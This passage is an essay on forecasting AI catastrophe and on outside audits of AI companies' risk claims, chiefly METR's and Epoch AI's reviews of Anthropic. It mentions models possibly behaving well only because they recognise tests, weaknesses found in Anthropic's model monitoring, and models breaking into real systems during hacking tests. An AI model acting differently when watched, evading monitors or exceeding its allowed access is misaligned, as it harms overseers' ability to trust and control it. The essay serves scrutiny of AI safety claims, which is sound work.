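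The popular arguments about AI, over its near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, made even poorer cruxes and would have changed few minds. Both sides already thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

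These dates depended on what each group treated as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group was extending a real pattern from the past, and forecasters face the same problem when a rule tells them to be conservative. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned at 40%.

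The organizers chose these participants because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent AI experts or superforecasters in general. The exercise was more useful for showing that time, effort and mutual understanding weren't enough to bring the two sides together.

### How the wording changes the answer

Two groups' forecasts can be compared only if both groups answered the same question. AI Impacts, which reanalysed the 95 old AI predictions, also surveys AI researchers. In its 2022 survey, it asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely humans' *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second risk can't be more likely than the first, because it is part of it. Perhaps mentioning loss of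 control made the danger easier to picture.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive are just as sensitive to the question's wording. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. That is a very long delay, since occupations are made of tasks. An auditor who compared one group's answer about tasks with another's about occupations would find a large disagreement that might not exist.

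The format in which people give their answers can change their estimates of very small probabilities by several orders of magnitude. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds, and gave examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Experts probably have firmer views than the public, but nobody has shown that the answer format doesn't affect their estimates too.

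Researchers can also misreport a question after asking it. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could be certain that progress would be middling and that 23% of the panel would still call it rapid. That expert would answer 23% while believing that rapid progress had no chance. The institute corrected its report after complaints from readers, including titotal, who had earlier audited the *AI 2027* model. They caught the mistake by reading the question, which required no knowledge of AI.

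### Should governments use these numbers?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), think these estimates are too weak to guide governments at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI extinction have none of these.

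Insurers can predict car accidents because there have been millions of them. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these involved a machine more intelligent than its makers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's AI rather than the future AI that people worry about.

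Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers know how often small ones hit and how much rarer larger ones are, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory exists of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks from a forecaster's record. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts on one common scoring rule and about a trillion on the squared-error rule.

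This goes too far, because in their example only one question in a hundred is about an event that unlikely. An organizer could ask only about such events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen, and if the 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none will. So when the true chances are one in a million, a few hundred questions would usually be enough to show that 1% is too high. Telling 0.01% from 0.0001% would take far more questions, and a forecaster who is good at rare events in general may still be bad at AI. But researchers could find out whether superforecasters or AI experts habitually exaggerate small risks.

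Narayanan and Kapoor also think that anyone who trusts either group should trust the superforecasters, since past research found that they do better than domain experts. The tournament's results, which came out a year later, don't support this. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

They have stronger evidence that the estimates vary widely. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. When people of similar skill who have spent months on the same evidence differ by a factor of 50 or more, a government shouldn't treat the median as a measurement.

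Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had already defended the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people who refuse to give numbers have to use words, which are less precise. For example, it is "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050 or that they will reach another galaxy, but the second is far less likely. He adds that a probability doesn't show how much its author knows. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know the basis for a figure can ask.

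Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle, but they complain that politicians won't ask. They point to Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Alexander's evidence that good forecasters' numbers are accurate also comes from ordinary questions, where someone could check the numbers. So he shows that it makes sense to state a probability of AI extinction, but not that anyone's estimate is accurate.

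A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to act as if the risk were high or low, even if nobody puts a number on it. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, which is a judgement about the same probabilities. One reader of their essay replied that uncertainty can support either side. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but doesn't reduce the risk.

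Their own advice is to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Some simple arithmetic shows how far that can go. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe this century, and suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%:

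$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.02%

A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below this threshold. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Both estimates are above the threshold, so both should want the safeguard, whoever is right. One sceptic said much the same: "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." If the safeguard meant stopping AI development at a cost of $10 trillion, the threshold would be 20%. The sceptics would then firmly oppose it and the concerned participants would be evenly split, and nobody has yet found a way to tell which group's estimate is closer to the truth.

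## Can outsiders audit the risk claims of AI companies?

A company's claim that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe is harder to check than an independent expert's estimate, because the company holds most of the evidence and earns money if people believe the claim. Outsiders have checked some of these claims. METR read confidential material and agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but did not agree with much of the company's argument. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a claim about a model's hacking ability using only public evidence, and could confirm about half of it.

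Showing that a model can do something is also easier than showing that it won't. One successful break-in proves that a model can hack. To argue that a model will never sabotage its developers' work, a company has to generalize from tests that it designed itself. Even an honest company can be wrong about its own safeguards. For example, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier.

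### METR's review of the misalignment case

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part on misalignment for METR in October. They read only the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more evidence for earlier reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used evidence that included interviews with Anthropic's staff, and METR (2026) got answers to more than two dozen questions for a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 model.

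Anthropic's case contains eight claims. The first is about the models' covert abilities, the next three are about their aims, and the two after that are about the safeguards that would stop a misaligned model. The last two are that the company has considered the right dangers and that nobody has deliberately trained a model to be treacherous.

The claims about models' aims depend on each other. For example, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour, and gave four arguments. None of the four supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can make a strong case if they are independent. If each halves the odds of misalignment, together they cut the odds by a factor of 16. But if models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, Anthropic's good experience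 with earlier models and its good results with the current ones could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic listed such test awareness among the limitations of its case.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

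It may seem not to matter why a risk is low, but the reason determines how long it will stay low. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong:

| | Company | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable of it | 2% | 2% |
| If so, the model is misaligned | 5% | 50% |
| If so, the safeguards fail | 20% | 60% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.6% |

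The company and the reviewer might both call the present risk low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the company's figure rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 15%. So METR's agreement about the models of mid-2026 gives little reassurance about more capable ones. That agreement depended mostly on Anthropic's claim about its models' covert abilities, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that those abilities may be stronger than it believes.

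### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much and had no way to find out. A direct test is better evidence than either version. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past parts of that monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

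The gap between versions also mattered for Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic wrote in the public report that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have told readers more. The wording mattered because METR had found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

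METR's own readers then faced the same problem. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing facts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same files might have reached a different answer.

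### Epoch AI's review from public evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described its hacking skills as a leap, and gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. In this case the company had a reason to overstate the risk, since a model too dangerous to release is also an impressive product. A sceptic quoted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

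Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) split the claim into two parts, finding a weakness in a program and then building an exploit, which is a working method of using that weakness to break in. An attacker has to do both, but a model could be much better at only one of them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI found that some people had called the two models equally good because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

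Epoch AI needed knowledge of the individual tests to interpret their scores. The ExploitGym benchmark has 898 real weaknesses, but its builders estimated that only 60–70% of them could lead to the required kind of break-in, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It made a smaller correction to another benchmark, CyberGym, but suspected that this wasn't enough, because the instructions didn't make it clear that a model had to use the particular weakness described. An auditor who relied only on the published percentages would have missed both problems.

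The evidence on finding weaknesses was much less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a much bigger search will find more weaknesses even if the searchers are no better. Several partners praised the model, though Epoch AI warned that organizations receiving free credits aren't neutral.

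The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, gave a less enthusiastic report. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but even a far better model would have found little if curl had hardly any bugs left. The startup AISLE had shown that small, freely available models could recognise some of the bugs Anthropic advertised, but recognising a bug in a passage someone has picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program.

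Epoch AI concluded that the leap in building exploits was real, but that the gain in finding weaknesses was uncertain and may have been mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which bugs matter. This is a good audit, and judging the two claims separately was more useful than an overall verdict of "hype" or "not hype" would have been.

Even so, many of the scores in the public evidence came from Anthropic, its partners or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), all of which had access to the model. AISI reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one simulation, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and every other model failed all ten, but Epoch AI couldn't add this result to its index because AISI hadn't published the average score. Epoch AI also couldn't confirm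 the details of one security company's results on a private benchmark.

Several groups can give a model the same locked system and see whether it gets in. This approach wouldn't have worked for the misalignment claim, because no benchmark shows what a model would do if it were confident that nobody was watching.

### Three generic scorecards

The best-known generic scorecard for AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got above a D in "existential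 safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that surpasses people.

The institute published the experts' average grades but, as with the climate auditors' averages, no measure of how much the raters agreed. Anthropic averaged 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3. Most of the panel may have graded Anthropic higher, or one or two people may have graded it much higher.

The companies' responses barely addressed the details. When Reuters asked about the December grades, xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies." Google DeepMind had said of the previous edition that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. That could well be true, since the grades were based on public documents and a survey. The index is most informative when the missing item is something that ought to be public, such as a plan for controlling much more capable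 AI.

STREAM has a narrower purpose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed it to help readers tell whether a company had reported its tests for chemical and biological dangers in enough detail to judge them. For example, the company should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how hard its staff tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and offered a three-page template for companies. They illustrated good reporting with examples rather than ranking the companies.

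A company could get full marks on STREAM for clearly describing a poor test, and a journalist might easily take a high score to mean that the model is safe. STREAM's most valuable item may be the question about what would have changed the company's conclusion, because a company that can't answer it has probably not run a meaningful test.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is for judging benchmarks that test AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Raters check whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and whether the builders disclose known faults. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found serious problems in most of them. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark, tau-bench, because some of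 the requests were impossible and the scoring counted inaction as correct.

Anyone can check such a finding by running the agent that does nothing, without a panel of raters, which makes it much stronger than a letter grade. Some of the same researchers had built CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that Epoch AI later included in its index. They applied the checklist to it and reduced its overestimate of AI agents' performance by 33%. They had an advantage over outside auditors because they understood the benchmark and could repair it.

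Neither STREAM nor the benchmark checklist came with a measure of agreement between independent teams of raters. Raters would probably agree most on the items that are least informative about danger, such as whether a company reported how many questions a test had.

### Professional audits

Financial auditors look at a company's bank records as well as its published accounts. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote similar auditing for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information should check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet suitable standards.

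Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels by how much an audit could rule out. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they also examine the organization, with more access to its staff and internal records. The third requires enough access to make serious deception by the company unlikely to succeed. At the fourth, auditors verify claims continuously, with safeguards strong enough that even rival governments might rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues want the first level to become normal and the most advanced companies to aim for the second soon. The third and fourth levels need methods that don't exist yet.

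These levels are useful because readers can't tell from the word "audited" what the auditors could have missed. METR's October review relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote, so it belongs at the bottom of the scale at best. Access has since improved. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic began on 15 October to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR publishing its risk analysis. But it kept the right to redact confidential information, and used that right heavily in the assessment three weeks later.

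Independence is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's reviews have been critical enough to show that it doesn't just approve what it reads, but readers can't know what a less friendly reviewer would have written.

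Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings. METR can publish its opinion and, if Anthropic shuts it out, say so, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't stop it.

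Payment can undermine an audit even when nobody lies. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. AVERI takes no money from the leading AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. METR depends on donors, who may also have opinions about AI but don't lose sales when an audit goes badly. They committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

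METR has found a sensible way to let companies respond to its reviews, which gives them credit for correcting mistakes but keeps those mistakes on the record. When METR told Anthropic about faults in the February 2026 report, the company planned corrections. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the planned changes. It explained the differences between the two and recommended the original to readers.

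### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

A small company might be unable to afford an audit of this kind. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, since the free credits Anthropic promised to Mythos Preview's first users could exceed everything METR raised in those six months. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Six evaluators can't read all the work of a company with thousands of employees, and the people best able to judge that work can usually earn more by joining the company. Auditors can save effort by asking several companies the same questions at once, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Small developers whose models are far behind the leading ones could reasonably get a lighter audit.

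Secrecy is a more serious objection, because every auditor with access is another way for secrets to get out. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it now holds much more valuable information. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the AI company's computers, but the company then controls their tools and could, in principle, watch what they look at.

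When a report is redacted, auditors are usually allowed to state how much their conclusion depends on the redacted material. This worked well in the four-company pilot, where METR could say that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. It worked less well when redactions removed most of the best evidence. In such cases, a second auditor with the same access but different loyalties could tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the first auditor's interpretation, without revealing any of it.

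Finally, companies may learn to satisfy the auditors instead of reducing the danger. A fixed list of required documents makes this more likely, because writing a policy is easier than following one. Auditors can respond by testing safeguards without a script, as METR's staff member did with the monitoring, and by asking for raw records instead of summaries.

Asking for raw records has already helped uncover one incident that a company's own search missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some files, which the company noticed in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Those files contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then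 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.
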